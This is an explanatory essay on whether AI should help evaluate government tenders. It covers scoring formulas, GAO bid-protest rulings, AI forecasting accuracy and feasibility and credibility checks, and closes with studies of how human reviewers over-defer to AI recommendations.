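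The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers used equal ones. The bullet with the best total was better at stopping an attacker than the standard one, and less likely to injure people or threaten bystanders. The city council adopted it. All but eight of the bullets were clearly inferior to some other bullet, and any sensible weights would have picked one of those eight, so the separate ratings had already narrowed the choice before anyone added them up.

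Averaging independent ratings also reduces the instability that Zhang and colleagues measured. Suppose an evaluator's scores for the bridge bids vary as much as the Duke researchers' overall scores did, after adjusting for the shorter scale, and the errors on each criterion are unrelated. If bid B is truly 0.4 points behind another bid, one evaluator's totals would put it ahead about 23% of the time. Averaging the totals of three independent evaluators would reduce this to about 10%.

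Page 143 bears on two criteria, so strict separation would cause trouble. The evaluators can avoid this by sharing findings before they rate and keeping their scores private until everyone has finished. The schedule evaluator then knows about the vacancy but doesn't know that her colleague gave bid A a 2 for staffing.

US source selection already has much of this structure, but the law limits how far the official who makes the final decision can rely on arithmetic.

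### The R&K decision

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) rules on many bid protests. *R&K Enterprise Solutions, Inc* (2022) concerned an Air Force contract for training, operations and administrative services for a base in Virginia. Evaluators gave each proposal 5, 4, 3 or 0 points on each of six criteria, and a published formula turned these into a total. CETA scored 443.33 and bid $140.0 million, while R&K scored 382.5 and bid $112.1 million.

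The evaluation board recommended CETA, reasoning that the government would gain "14.7% more value in technical superiority" for 22.1% more money. Both percentages use the midpoint between the two bids as the base. Compared with R&K's bid, CETA's had 15.9% more points and cost 24.9% more. A bigger problem is that points do not measure value the way dollars measure price. On this scale 3 meant adequate and 5 exceptional, but an exceptional approach is not necessarily worth exactly two-thirds more than an adequate one.

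The official who made the award described CETA's strengths, noted that its score was 10% above the next-highest bidder's, and did not mention R&K. According to Blank Rome's *60-Second Sustains*, a law firm's case summary, the Air Force argued that the official had relied on the board's reasoning. GAO still upheld the protest, but only on the trade-off, and accepted the evaluators' scores. PubKGroup's *How Did the Agency Flub this Best-Value Tradeoff?* explains that GAO considers it unreasonable to choose a winner by applying point scores mechanically, without comparing the merits of the bids. GAO recommended that the Air Force redo the trade-off.

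According to an article on Wifcon, a website about federal contracting, GAO has never opposed numerical scoring in principle and treats all ratings, whether numbers, colours or words, as guides to a decision. The rule still applies when an agency replaces points with adjectives. PubKGroup reports another case in which GAO faulted a mechanical trade-off based on ratings in words.

The requirement means that someone has to examine what produced the totals. In the bridge tender, the official would have to write that bid A leads by 0.4 because it would finish five months sooner, which outweighs bid B's stronger staffing. Writing that gives her a reason to ask whether company A has the staff to finish in 9 months, and the answer is on page 143. Company B also gets an explanation it can challenge.

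The R&K decision also allows evaluators to consider facts that nobody anticipated. The evaluators had criticised R&K for not discussing specific areas of knowledge, such as a well-known cybersecurity framework that the tender did not mention. GAO allowed the criticism because the omission reasonably fell within a published criterion, the bidder's understanding of the work. An evaluator could likewise record the sale of company B's supplier under the schedule criterion if the sale threatened delivery.

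However, the requirement gives the final combination back to a person, which is the step people do worst in Dawes's evidence. An official could prefer bid A and find reasons afterwards. An agency can also lose a protest over a sound decision. A commentary on LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, describes a case in which GAO did not necessarily think the trade-off was wrong but could not tell from the written record whether it was reasonable.

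An agency can keep most of the benefit of both methods by calculating the totals first, then having the official explain, criterion by criterion, why she accepts or departs from the resulting ranking. The agency can then check her preference against the totals and use her explanation to check the scores.

### Why an LLM is not a formula

These results do not show that an LLM should rate bids. A weighted sum gives 4.3 whenever someone enters 4, 5 and 4, and taking one point off the schedule score always lowers the total by 0.3. An LLM's score for the same bid can change with the wording of the request or from one run to the next. Even an LLM that gave the same answer every time would have no published weights for the criteria, so nobody could work out in advance how many points bid A should lose for the vacancy.

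An LLM that scores a whole bid also collects and combines the information in one step. If it gives bid A a high score, the evaluator can't tell whether the LLM missed page 143 or read it and gave it little weight. With a weighted sum, she can look at the staffing score and ask the person who gave it.

Dawes found that formulas built to copy judges outperformed the judges, but this doesn't show that an LLM trained on past ratings would too. The formulas had fixed weights, and random weights did about as well. Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing an LLM when they adjusted an LLM-based scoring system to match researchers' first round of ratings and used it to choose new ideas for the second round. The researchers rated the new selection 0.29 points higher than the first, but the score of the one idea that had not changed rose by 0.44, so the higher ratings don't show that the selection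 improved.

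## Judging risk, feasibility and credibility

A formula can combine an evaluator's scores, but someone has to supply them, and scores for risk, feasibility and credibility are the hardest to supply. The Baroni Center says these judgements require context, experience and interpretation, which fairly describes how people make them now. But each judgement also includes some questions that a machine can answer well and others that neither a machine nor a person can answer from the bid alone.

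### Risk

An evaluator who calls a bid "risky" could mean that the bidder will probably finish late, that a late finish would do serious harm, or that the agency shouldn't accept that chance of harm. These are judgements of probability, consequence and tolerance, and each depends on different evidence.

People usually estimate probability from the plan. They read the 9-month schedule, look for steps that could go wrong and allow extra time for each, which leaves out any trouble that nobody thought of. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, developed an alternative called reference-class forecasting. The forecaster chooses a group of comparable past projects, works out how far each one overran, and uses that range, which already includes the effect of unforeseen delays, to predict the new one.

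Suppose the agency has records of 20 completed contracts for monitoring systems, six of which began with a key post vacant. The table applies each group's median overrun to the two bids.

| Past contracts used | Median overrun | Bid A (promises 9 months) | Bid B (promises 14 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 30% | 11.7 months | 18.2 months |
| The 6 with a key post vacant | 90% | 17.1 months | |
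| The 14 with a full team | 15% | | 16.1 months |

The 30% figure gives the agency a more realistic idea of when it will have a working system, but it doesn't help the agency choose between the bids, because it lengthens both schedules by the same proportion. Once the agency matches each bid to the more similar group, company B's expected schedule is slightly shorter. But the figure for bid A now depends on six contracts, and one unusual project could change it considerably. A narrower group is more relevant but contains fewer cases, so someone has to decide how narrow the group should be and give a reason.

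An AI could do most of the work of reading the 20 files, extracting the promised and actual dates, and calculating the overruns. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, argues that AI's main advantage over human forecasters is that it can base almost every part of a forecast on historical rates, and do in half an hour what would take the author a week. But the AI can't calculate the overruns if the agency never recorded when its past systems started working.

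The consequences of a delay depend mostly on facts that the agency knows and the bidders don't. Engineers may be able to inspect the bridge by hand in the meantime, or the agency may have to close a lane. An AI can suggest questions, but it won't find the answers in bid A.

How much risk to tolerate is a choice, and two agencies could read the same forecasts correctly but choose differently. Suppose company A is $1 million cheaper than company B, but its forecast chance of leaving the bridge without a working system in the second winter is 40%, compared with 25% for company B. An agency that can easily inspect its bridge might take the saving, while an agency whose bridge is already cracking might refuse it. Flyvbjerg's method requires the buyer to state how large a chance of overrun it will accept before it can read a completion date from the past results.

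If an evaluator asks an LLM whether the risk in a bid is "acceptable", the answer will depend on a level of risk tolerance that no official chose. The evaluator should instead ask how likely the risk is to occur. Officials can then apply the agency's own tolerance, which they should set before they open the bids so that nobody adjusts it to favour a particular bidder.

### How well AI forecasts

AI has become much better at estimating probabilities. On 5 September 2026, an AI won for the first time in the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AIs came second and fifth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether any US state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. One developer in Texas built the winning bot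 in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

The Cup's entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in accuracy.

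One weakness of that comparison, which the Institute acknowledges, is that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that they worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is reasonable. Metaculus also runs a series that compares bots with professional forecasters. In early 2026, the series had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the professionals still led individual bots on its leaderboard.

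So the best AI systems are close to the best human forecasters on questions about public events, and may have caught up. It's less clear that they could forecast a single contract as well, because they would have less information. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction platforms, and forecasters see the platform's current price, which reflects what other people expect. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculated that 442 forecasters did worse than the price they were given and that none reliably beat it, including the superforecasters. The benchmark's other questions concern data series such as share prices. AI systems do well on these without a market forecast to copy, but they have years of past values to work from. Bid A has no prediction market price, and few agencies will have a long record of similar contracts.

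Evaluating a tender also involves conditional questions, such as whether the system will be working in 9 months if the agency chooses company A. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, the Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts there expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on such questions.

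The agency may also need to know why contracts that begin with a vacancy tend to finish late. The vacancy may hold up the work, or badly run companies may both struggle to hire and finish late. In the second case, making company A fill the post would help less than the past results suggest. An accurate forecast for bid A as it stands would not show which explanation is right.

Company B also promises to finish in 14 months, while the Cup covers only about four. Forecasts are usually less accurate for more distant events. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead about as reliably as regular forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. Competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test them rigorously over several years.

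An agency could cheaply run its own test of AI forecasts. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. The agency could get an AI forecast of whether each of the twelve bidders would finish on time, store the forecasts where the evaluators can't see them, and compare the winner's forecast with the result. One contract would prove little, since a company with a 30% chance of finishing on time will sometimes do so. After several dozen contracts, the agency could check whether about 30% of those with a 30% forecast had finished on time.

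*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) applied this approach to 30 technology ventures raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The LLMs ranked the ventures while fundraising was under way, so they could not have learned the results in training, and the researchers compared the LLMs' forecasts with those of 346 managers and three investors. But an agency needs to predict whether a venture will deliver a product that works, which is harder to observe than whether it raises money.

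### Feasibility

A plan can fail because its parts contradict each other, because the technology can't do what the company promises, or because the company can't carry out an otherwise sound plan. A single feasibility score combines all three.

A machine is most useful for finding contradictions. Suppose bid A allows three months for design, four for installation and two for testing, with each stage starting when the previous one ends. These stages fill all nine months. The bid also says the lead engineer will oversee the design. If the company takes three months to hire that engineer and can't start designing until then, it will finish in 12 months at the earliest. If it can do half the design before the engineer starts, it could finish in 10.5 months. An LLM can extract the tasks and their order, and ordinary scheduling software can do the calculation.

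The evaluator should check the extracted tasks before relying on the result. In the planted-defect tests described earlier, a small LLM identified only 27% of timeline defects at best. Even with the right tasks, the software can't determine how much of the design work can start without a lead engineer. For that, she needs an engineer's opinion or an answer from company A.

Whether a bid is technically possible depends on facts outside it, many of them public. Suppose company A promises that its sensors will run for five years on a battery that stores 10,000 milliamp-hours. If each sensor draws 1 milliamp on average, the battery will last 10,000 hours, or about 14 months. An AI can find the sensors' data sheets and do this calculation for all twelve bids. It can't confirm from a data sheet that the sensors will detect cracks on this bridge, with its traffic and weather, so someone has to test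 them there.

A company's ability to deliver depends on its people, suppliers, finances and other commitments during the project. Companies describe these selectively in their bids. A company can write a consistent plan around technology that works and still lack the staff to carry it out, as may be the case with bid A.

### How well experts and models predict what will work

The usual argument for leaving feasibility judgements to people is that experienced evaluators can tell what will work. Two studies of AI research tested this claim by comparing predictions with results.

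In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked people and models to predict which of two described methods would perform better. The pairs came from conference papers whose experiments had already shown the answer. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool for searching earlier papers. They then tested it on 1,585 newer pairs and asked 25 experts to judge 45 of these, with five experts on each pair.

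| Who predicted | Correct, out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 22 (48.9%) |
| Best expert on each topic, identified afterwards | 27 (60.0%) |
| Trained GPT-4.1 with search | 29 (64.4%) |

The experts' majority answers did no better than a coin toss. The experts also agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict. Their individual answers matched the majority 75% of the time, while five people tossing coins would match theirs about 69% of the time.

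The model's lead is only seven pairs, which could be chance. Its 77% accuracy on the full test set is stronger evidence that it had learned something, though no experts attempted the full set. Models without the special training scored about 50%, which Wen and colleagues describe as random guessing. This may be too harsh, because the researchers asked each question twice, with the two methods in opposite orders, and counted the answer as wrong if it changed. A model that guessed at random each time would therefore have scored about 25%.

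An agency would find this system hard to copy. Each training pair had a known winner because researchers had tried both methods, whereas an agency tries only the winning bid. The system also gives no usable reasons for its predictions. When the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering, its accuracy was only 48%, so an evaluator who wanted explanations would have to accept poor predictions.

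A later study, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), trained smaller models that matched or beat frontier models at a similar task. The test covered only language-processing research and did not establish how well the predictions would work for shortlisting ideas.

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) examined experts' ratings more directly. Experts had already scored written ideas for new ways of instructing LLMs. The researchers randomly assigned these ideas to 43 people, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one and then wrote a short paper on it. A panel of 58 experts scored the results without knowing whether each idea had come from a person or an AI.

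The scores ideas received on paper barely predicted their scores after execution. The rank correlation between the two overall scores was 0.12 for the 19 human ideas and -0.09 for the 24 AI ideas. For effectiveness, the measure closest to feasibility, the correlations were -0.09 and 0.11. With so few ideas, true correlations as high as 0.5 remain plausible. Disagreement between reviewers would also have lowered the correlations, even if the original reviewers had some foresight.

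The reviewers' comments suggest that the predictions were poor partly because some reviewers, when scoring an idea before execution, assumed it would work. One said an idea would be worthy of any conference if the experiments succeeded, but that their success was hard to predict. An evaluator could make the same mistake with bid A by scoring its schedule 5 out of 5 because 9 months would be excellent, without asking whether the company can achieve it. The agency can avoid this by asking separately how valuable the promised result would be and how likely the company is to deliver it.

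These studies show that expertise in a subject doesn't guarantee that someone can predict what will work. They don't show that engineers are equally poor judges of bridge contracts, because most construction and monitoring work repeats methods that someone has used before, while research ideas are new by design. The studies also overlap, since Si worked on both, and Wen and colleagues' extra test, in which their system got 21 of 33 unpublished pairs right, appears to use the same executed projects. An agency that trusts its evaluators' feasibility ratings should compare past ratings with how those contracts turned out.

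### Credibility

A company writes a proposal to win a contract, so it has a reason to present its staff and methods favourably. It also usually knows much more about them than the agency does. An evaluator judging credibility has to ask whether the company would have written the same text if its claims were untrue. If so, the text gives her no reason to believe them.

By this test, Company A's admission on page 143 that it has no lead engineer is more credible than its 9-month promise. The admission is probably true because the company gains nothing by making it, whereas the company would promise a short schedule whether or not it could meet one. An LLM that gives every statement in a bid equal weight would miss this difference, though an evaluator could ask it to list the admissions separately.

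Detailed, well-organised writing used to give evaluators some indirect evidence of a company's expertise and commitment. For example, a company needed someone who understood sensor maintenance to write a convincing maintenance plan, and the effort discouraged companies that weren't serious. Now an LLM can draft a plausible plan in minutes for a company that has never maintained a sensor. The plan may still be good, but its quality no longer shows that anyone at the company could carry it out.

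The results from Si and colleagues give some support to this concern. The table shows average scores out of 10.

| | AI ideas on paper | AI ideas after execution | Human ideas on paper | Human ideas after execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Experts reading the proposals scored the AI ideas higher than the human ones on every measure. After execution, the AI ideas scored lower on every measure, although the differences were small enough to be chance when the researchers compared the ideas' average scores. Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas, so the experts had overrated them more than the human ones.

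Some of the AI's plans included steps that were impractical or impossible. One relied on data from a collection that did not exist. Six included studies with human participants, but the people carrying out the ideas used automatic tests instead to save time and money. For one of these ideas, the planned study with native speakers had been a major reason for its high excitement score. But removing the six ideas did not change the main result. The experiment also tested the ideas as well as the writing, so it can't show how much of the fall in scores came from persuasive wording.

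*The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) uses US research funding data to compare the estimated use of LLMs in proposals with funding success, and LLM use in funded grants with the number of publications and highly cited papers that followed. Among National Institutes of Health awards that began between 2023 and 2025, LLM use clustered around two levels, so reviewers may be comparing proposals written in different ways. A link between LLM use and funding success would not by itself show that writing quality has become a weaker signal of a proposal's merit, because an LLM might help a good researcher explain a good project. The stronger test is whether well-written proposals now predict good results less reliably than they used to.

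### Checking outside the text

If the text is weak evidence, the evaluator needs evidence that a company that performs poorly would find harder to produce. References are the most familiar kind, but companies tend to choose satisfied clients as referees. Specific questions help, because "When did the system start working, and when had the company promised it?" is harder to answer with vague praise than "Were you satisfied?" The agency can also contact clients that the company didn't list.

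In an interview, the people who would do the work have to explain it. An evaluator could ask company B's lead engineer how the team would tell a real crack from a faulty sensor, and then ask what happens if that method fails. A consultant or an LLM may have written the bid, but the engineer should be answering without their help. A demonstration goes further by testing the sensors themselves. Each shortlisted company could attach its sensors to a beam with known cracks, and the agency could count the cracks the sensors miss and the false alarms they raise.

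The agency can require each named staff member to sign a commitment with a start date. It can also make the company pay for delays. A company that guessed it could finish in 9 months would risk a large bill by agreeing, unlike one that expects to finish on time.

AI can draft questions from the weak points in each bid, transcribe interviews, compare CVs with public records and find earlier contracts that a bidder did not mention. But the agency has to plan the checks before it publishes the tender, because evaluators can assess bidders only on the announced factors. It also has to apply the same checks to every bidder at the same stage.

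### The JANUS protest

A bid protest shows how little a proposal can reveal about who will do the work. In GAO's *JANUS Research Group, LLC* (2026), the US Army had chosen Soliel over JANUS to support software used by Army Futures Command. Both companies received the same rating for technical approach, and Soliel's price was $42.4 million, compared with $51.5 million for JANUS. Soliel had proposed its own director of enterprise programmes as programme manager, a key post.

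JANUS argued that Soliel never intended to use the person it had named. It said that Soliel had contacted JANUS's own programme manager about the job in January 2025, shortly after the Army asked for proposals, and had tried to hire that manager after the award in June and again in September. JANUS called this a "bait and switch", in which a company names one person to win the contract and then supplies another.

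To prove a bait and switch, a losing company must show that the winner knowingly or negligently claimed it would rely on specific people without a reasonable basis for expecting to provide them, that the agency relied on that claim, and that this reliance materially affected the evaluation. GAO denied the protest because attempts to recruit someone else do not, on their own, prove that the original claim was false. Soliel's proposal had also said it would hire some of the existing contractor's staff.

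An AI that checked Soliel's proposal would have found a named manager with a relevant job title. It could have confirmed his position from his LinkedIn page, which was part of the protest record. Neither the proposal nor the page could show whether he would run the project. GAO also generally does not review whether proposed staff turn up, because it treats that as a matter of managing the contract. An agency that wants a named person to do the work should therefore get a commitment before the award and write it into the contract.

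Company A admitted in its bid that it had a vacancy. If evaluators penalise that admission but accept every named engineer without checking, companies will learn to name engineers who might not be available. Bids would then look better staffed, but the agency would know less about who will do the work.

### Four reasons for keeping these judgements with people

Objections to delegating these judgements combine four different problems, and better models would solve only part of them.

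Page 143 does not show whether company A has a candidate or whether that person has accepted. A better model will overlook less of what the bid contains, search public records more thoroughly and ask better follow-up questions, but it still can't discover facts that nobody has disclosed. Human evaluators can't either, so the gap is a reason to collect more evidence, and not in itself a reason to prefer a person's guess to a machine's.

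Outcome data are also missing. Better models may learn from fewer examples, but without outcome data nobody can show that their predictions are accurate. Agencies could partly solve this by recording what each winner promised and delivered. The lack of data also weakens the case for relying on human experience, because an evaluator who never hears how her past choices turned out can't learn much from them.

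The agency would have to make value choices even with a perfect forecast. If an AI could predict exactly how likely each company was to leave the bridge unmonitored next winter, the agency would still have to decide how much to pay to reduce that chance. Greater accuracy doesn't give a model the authority to set the agency's risk tolerance, but the model can apply the tolerance officials choose or show them how their choice affects the ranking.

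Someone must also be answerable for the result. If the sensors arrive late and engineers miss a crack, the public can demand an explanation from an official and remove her from her post. A better model might make that failure less likely, but it could not be held accountable in her place. A later section covers legal accountability.

An agency that keeps feasibility ratings with people should therefore be clear about why. If the only reason is that today's models predict badly, it should be ready to reconsider when they improve, but higher test scores don't affect the argument that officials must choose how much risk the public bears.

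### If company A fills the vacancy

Suppose the agency negotiates with the bidders and asks company A about page 143. The company sends a letter signed by an engineer who agrees to start six weeks after the award. The company still promises 9 months.

The evaluator first checks whether the letter is credible by confirming the commitment with the engineer and asking whether it depends on anything, such as a visa or release from a current job. An AI can compare the engineer's CV with public records and suggest questions about past projects. The agency asks company B's lead engineer for the same commitment.

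The scheduling software then moves the engineer's start date. If none of the design work can begin without the engineer, the earliest finish is 10.5 months. Company A says its existing staff can survey the bridge and order sensors during the six weeks. The evaluator asks a structural engineer whether that is realistic, because the answer determines how much of the delay the company can recover.

The past contracts are now less helpful because Bid A no longer belongs with the six that began with a vacancy and no candidate, but its team is not fully in place either. If the agency recorded when those six companies filled their vacancies, an AI can check whether the ones that hired quickly finished sooner. With so few cases, the evaluator should treat the result as a rough guide and give a range.

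She might then record two findings: "The company has a signed commitment from a lead engineer, which reduces the staffing weakness. The schedule still assumes that design starts immediately, which increases the risk of finishing after 9 months." She can produce evidence for both at a debriefing. The source selection authority can then decide whether a probable finish after 9 months, with an engineer new to the company, is worth more to the agency than company B's slower plan and settled team.

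## What happens when people review an AI's assessment

When company A sent its letter, the evaluator used AI to compare records and move dates, but wrote both findings herself. An agency short of time might instead let an LLM propose the rating and ask her to approve or change it. She would still have the final say, but she could correct only the mistakes she noticed, and people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

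### The arithmetic of human review

Suppose an AI decides whether each of 100 bids is acceptable and gets 10 wrong. A reviewer then checks all 100 decisions. She corrects 40% of the errors, which leaves 6, but also wrongly overrides 5% of the 90 correct decisions, which adds 4.5. The total is now 10.5, so the agency has paid for 100 reviews without reducing the number of errors.

If the AI's error rate is *e*, and the reviewer overrides a share *c* of its wrong decisions and a share *w* of its correct ones, the final error rate is:

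*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Review therefore reduces errors only if *c* ÷ *w* is greater than (1 − *e*) ÷ *e*. When the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the reviewer has to be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong decision as a correct one. This reviewer is only eight times as likely. The table shows how she would do with a less accurate AI and a more accurate one.

| AI's errors in 100 bids | Errors left after her review |
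|---|---|
| 30 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 6.1 |

She is equally skilled in every row, but she removes over a quarter of the weak AI's errors and triples the strong AI's.

The result also depends on which decisions she reviews. Suppose the AI rejects 30 of the 100 bids, 6 of them wrongly, and passes 70, 4 of them wrongly. She corrects 2.4 errors and adds 1.2 when she reviews the rejections, but corrects 1.6 and adds 3.3 when she reviews the passes. If she reviewed only the rejections, the total number of errors would fall to 8.8 with less than a third of the work, and she would be checking for wrongful rejections, the mistakes that do the most harm.

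The calculation suits decisions that are clearly right or wrong. For a rating, an agency would have to define an error as a rating that differs from the one a careful panel would have given, but panels disagree with each other.

### The MIT Solve experiment

The 40% and 5% are invented. The most relevant real evidence comes from an experiment with MIT Solve, the competition organiser whose screening tool an earlier section described. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues asked 228 people to screen 48 entries picked at random from the 531 submitted to a 2024 competition on health equity. Of the screeners, 72 were experts (MIT Solve's staff, judges and affiliates) and 156 were community screeners, mostly undergraduate business students.

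The screeners applied five criteria. MIT Solve considered three objective: whether the project had at least a prototype, addressed the question and used technology. It considered the other two subjective: whether the application was complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to merit outside review. A timer allowed 2.5 minutes per entry.

Each screener worked in two of three conditions, chosen at random. In one, they received no advice. In another, they saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the entry on each criterion. In the third, they also saw GPT-4's written reasons. Everyone could read the full entry and open an AI-written summary of it, so even the screeners without advice had some help from AI.

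The table shows how often the screeners' decisions matched GPT-4's. Screeners without advice could not see its recommendation, so their figures show how often people would have agreed with it anyway.

| | No advice | Bare recommendation | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Entries GPT-4 would pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Entries GPT-4 would fail | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |

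Advice from GPT-4 raised screeners' agreement with it by about 20 percentage points, and the increase was largest when GPT-4 recommended rejection. As a result, screeners with advice were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry. They were no faster, although the timer left little room for differences in speed.

GPT-4 recommended rejecting 28 of the 48 entries (58%), while the figures in the table imply that people without advice rejected only about 31%. The gap is partly due to the threshold the researchers chose. They counted an entry as passing a criterion only if GPT-4 gave it a score of at least 75%, because MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the entries. They call this threshold somewhat arbitrary. With a lower one, GPT-4 would have recommended fewer rejections and the screeners would probably have made fewer, so whoever sets the threshold can influence the result.

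Adding reasons to GPT-4's recommendations made little difference overall. But when GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on a subjective criterion, screeners who saw its reasons followed the advice 12 points more often than those who saw only the recommendation. On the objective criteria, the reasons made no significant difference. This is a bad pattern for an agency, because a screener can look up whether a project has a prototype but has no single fact to look up when GPT-4 writes that a project isn't good enough.

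The experts were as easily influenced as the students. However, the researchers counted people as experts because of their connection with MIT Solve, not their knowledge of health technology. The result shows that familiarity with the competition did not make screeners harder to influence, but it is weaker evidence about specialists judging work in their own field.

### Whether the advice improved decisions

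Following an AI more often is good if the AI is right. To measure the quality of the screeners' decisions, the researchers compared them with in-depth evaluations by experts. There were four experts, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a blog post by the company Okoone about the newest version of the study.

The versions of the study report different results. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reported that, across 3,002 decisions, people screened better with AI recommendations than without them, whether or not the recommendations came with reasons. Adding reasons did not improve screening further and may have led screeners to reject more unconventional entries with high potential. But *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes the newest version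 as finding that recommendations improved decisions only when given without reasons. The newest version also reports that reasons substantially increased wrong rejections.

So the 2025 version supports giving screeners recommendations with or without reasons, while the 2026 version supports only recommendations without reasons. Both versions found that people followed recommendations more often when they came with reasons, but were no more accurate, and this shared result is safer to rely on. Neither Wright nor Okoone gives a figure for the improvement or for the increase in wrong rejections. There were only 48 entries, so GPT-4 can have wrongly advised rejecting only a limited number of them, and a few unusual projects could have had a large effect.

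The experiment is most relevant to early screening. An evaluator reading a 200-page bid has hours rather than 2.5 minutes, and expects to defend her rating. According to Okoone, the researchers want to test later stages, where people have more information and stronger reasons to check the AI.

### Written reasons in other experiments

Two studies from May 2026 also found that written explanations were more persuasive than useful. *Evaluating the False Trust* (2026) tested how people responded to an LLM's answers accompanied by its step-by-step reasoning or by an explanation written afterwards. Both made people more likely to accept the answer, whether or not it was correct. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) studied an LLM's explanations of forecasts of energy demand and similar data. It kept the quality of the explanations consistently high and tested different aspects of their usefulness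 in five experiments, with 2,730 judgements on 60 cases. Its subtitle calls the explanations "trust heuristics rather than decision aids", meaning that people took a good explanation as a reason to trust the forecast, but it did not help them decide.

There is good evidence on the other side. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested four kinds of AI support for people answering questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test.

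| What people saw | Followed the AI when it was right | Recovered when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities for the answers | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| An explanation by an LLM | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Judging by the figures, the AI was right about 60% of the time. People with the LLM's explanations therefore did much better than the AI alone, while the other three groups would have scored higher by accepting every answer. They overrode more than 30% of the AI's correct answers and lost more marks that way than they gained by correcting its wrong ones. Even the people with the LLM's explanations left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

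The same researchers found a different pattern on another task, where people caught 16.2% of the AI's errors when it explained itself, compared with 37.5% when they saw a probability instead. The first version of the paper presented this as a "Persuasion Paradox", according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026). In August 2026, the researchers changed the title, reported that the differences in error recovery on that task were not statistically significant (p = 0.055), and concluded that no single kind of support works everywhere.

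SmarterArticles argues that explanations help when readers can check them. This would fit the LSAT result, because the question itself contains what a reader needs to test the argument. In the bridge tender, "The lead engineer has not yet been hired (page 143)" is easy to check, unlike "The company's approach lacks ambition". "The staffing plan is strong" may look checkable, but page references supporting it would not reveal that the LLM had overlooked page 143.

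The reviewer's knowledge may matter as much as the explanation. In August 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a study in which primary care doctors and people without medical training looked at images of skin conditions with AI help. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) reports that the untrained participants deferred to the AI even when it was wrong, while the doctors were more likely to catch its errors. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (DHInsights, 2026) adds that explanations could do more harm than good in some situations.

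This seems to conflict with the MIT Solve result, but the doctors were experts in the subject they were judging. An agency should therefore not assume that a senior official can review an AI's rating of crack sensors as well as a structural engineer could. A reviewer who could not have rated the bid without the AI is poorly placed to notice the AI's mistakes.

### Why reviewers defer

An evaluator who sees "good" before she reads the staffing plan may start from that rating and adjust too little, which is called anchoring. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) studied this in an experiment with 290 people. Some received an AI's recommendation, while others used a design that helped them weigh possible answers for themselves. The two groups performed equally well, but those who received recommendations required less evidence before deciding and made a different mix of errors.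 Experts were as susceptible as novices. An agency that checked only overall accuracy would have missed these differences.

Coherence also makes an assessment more convincing than it should be. In the 2025 version of the MIT Solve study, screeners were more likely to follow GPT-4 when its reasons were persuasive and consistent across the criteria. But consistency can come from a single mistake. If an LLM misses the vacancy in bid A, it may praise the team under staffing, the early finish under schedule and the smooth handover under maintenance. The evaluator then sees three assessments that seem to support one another, although all three depend on the LLM having missed the vacancy.

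People sometimes stop reasoning for themselves altogether, which researchers at the University of Pennsylvania call "cognitive surrender". PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes their first experiment, in which participants solved seven logic puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and some participants could consult a chatbot. *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* reports that, across the whole project, 1,372 participants accepted the AI's faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time.

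If the reviewer in the opening example caught only 20% of the AI's errors, she would leave 12.5 errors in 100 bids instead of 10.5. However, the participants worked on logic puzzles, not bids, and had no professional duty to get them right.

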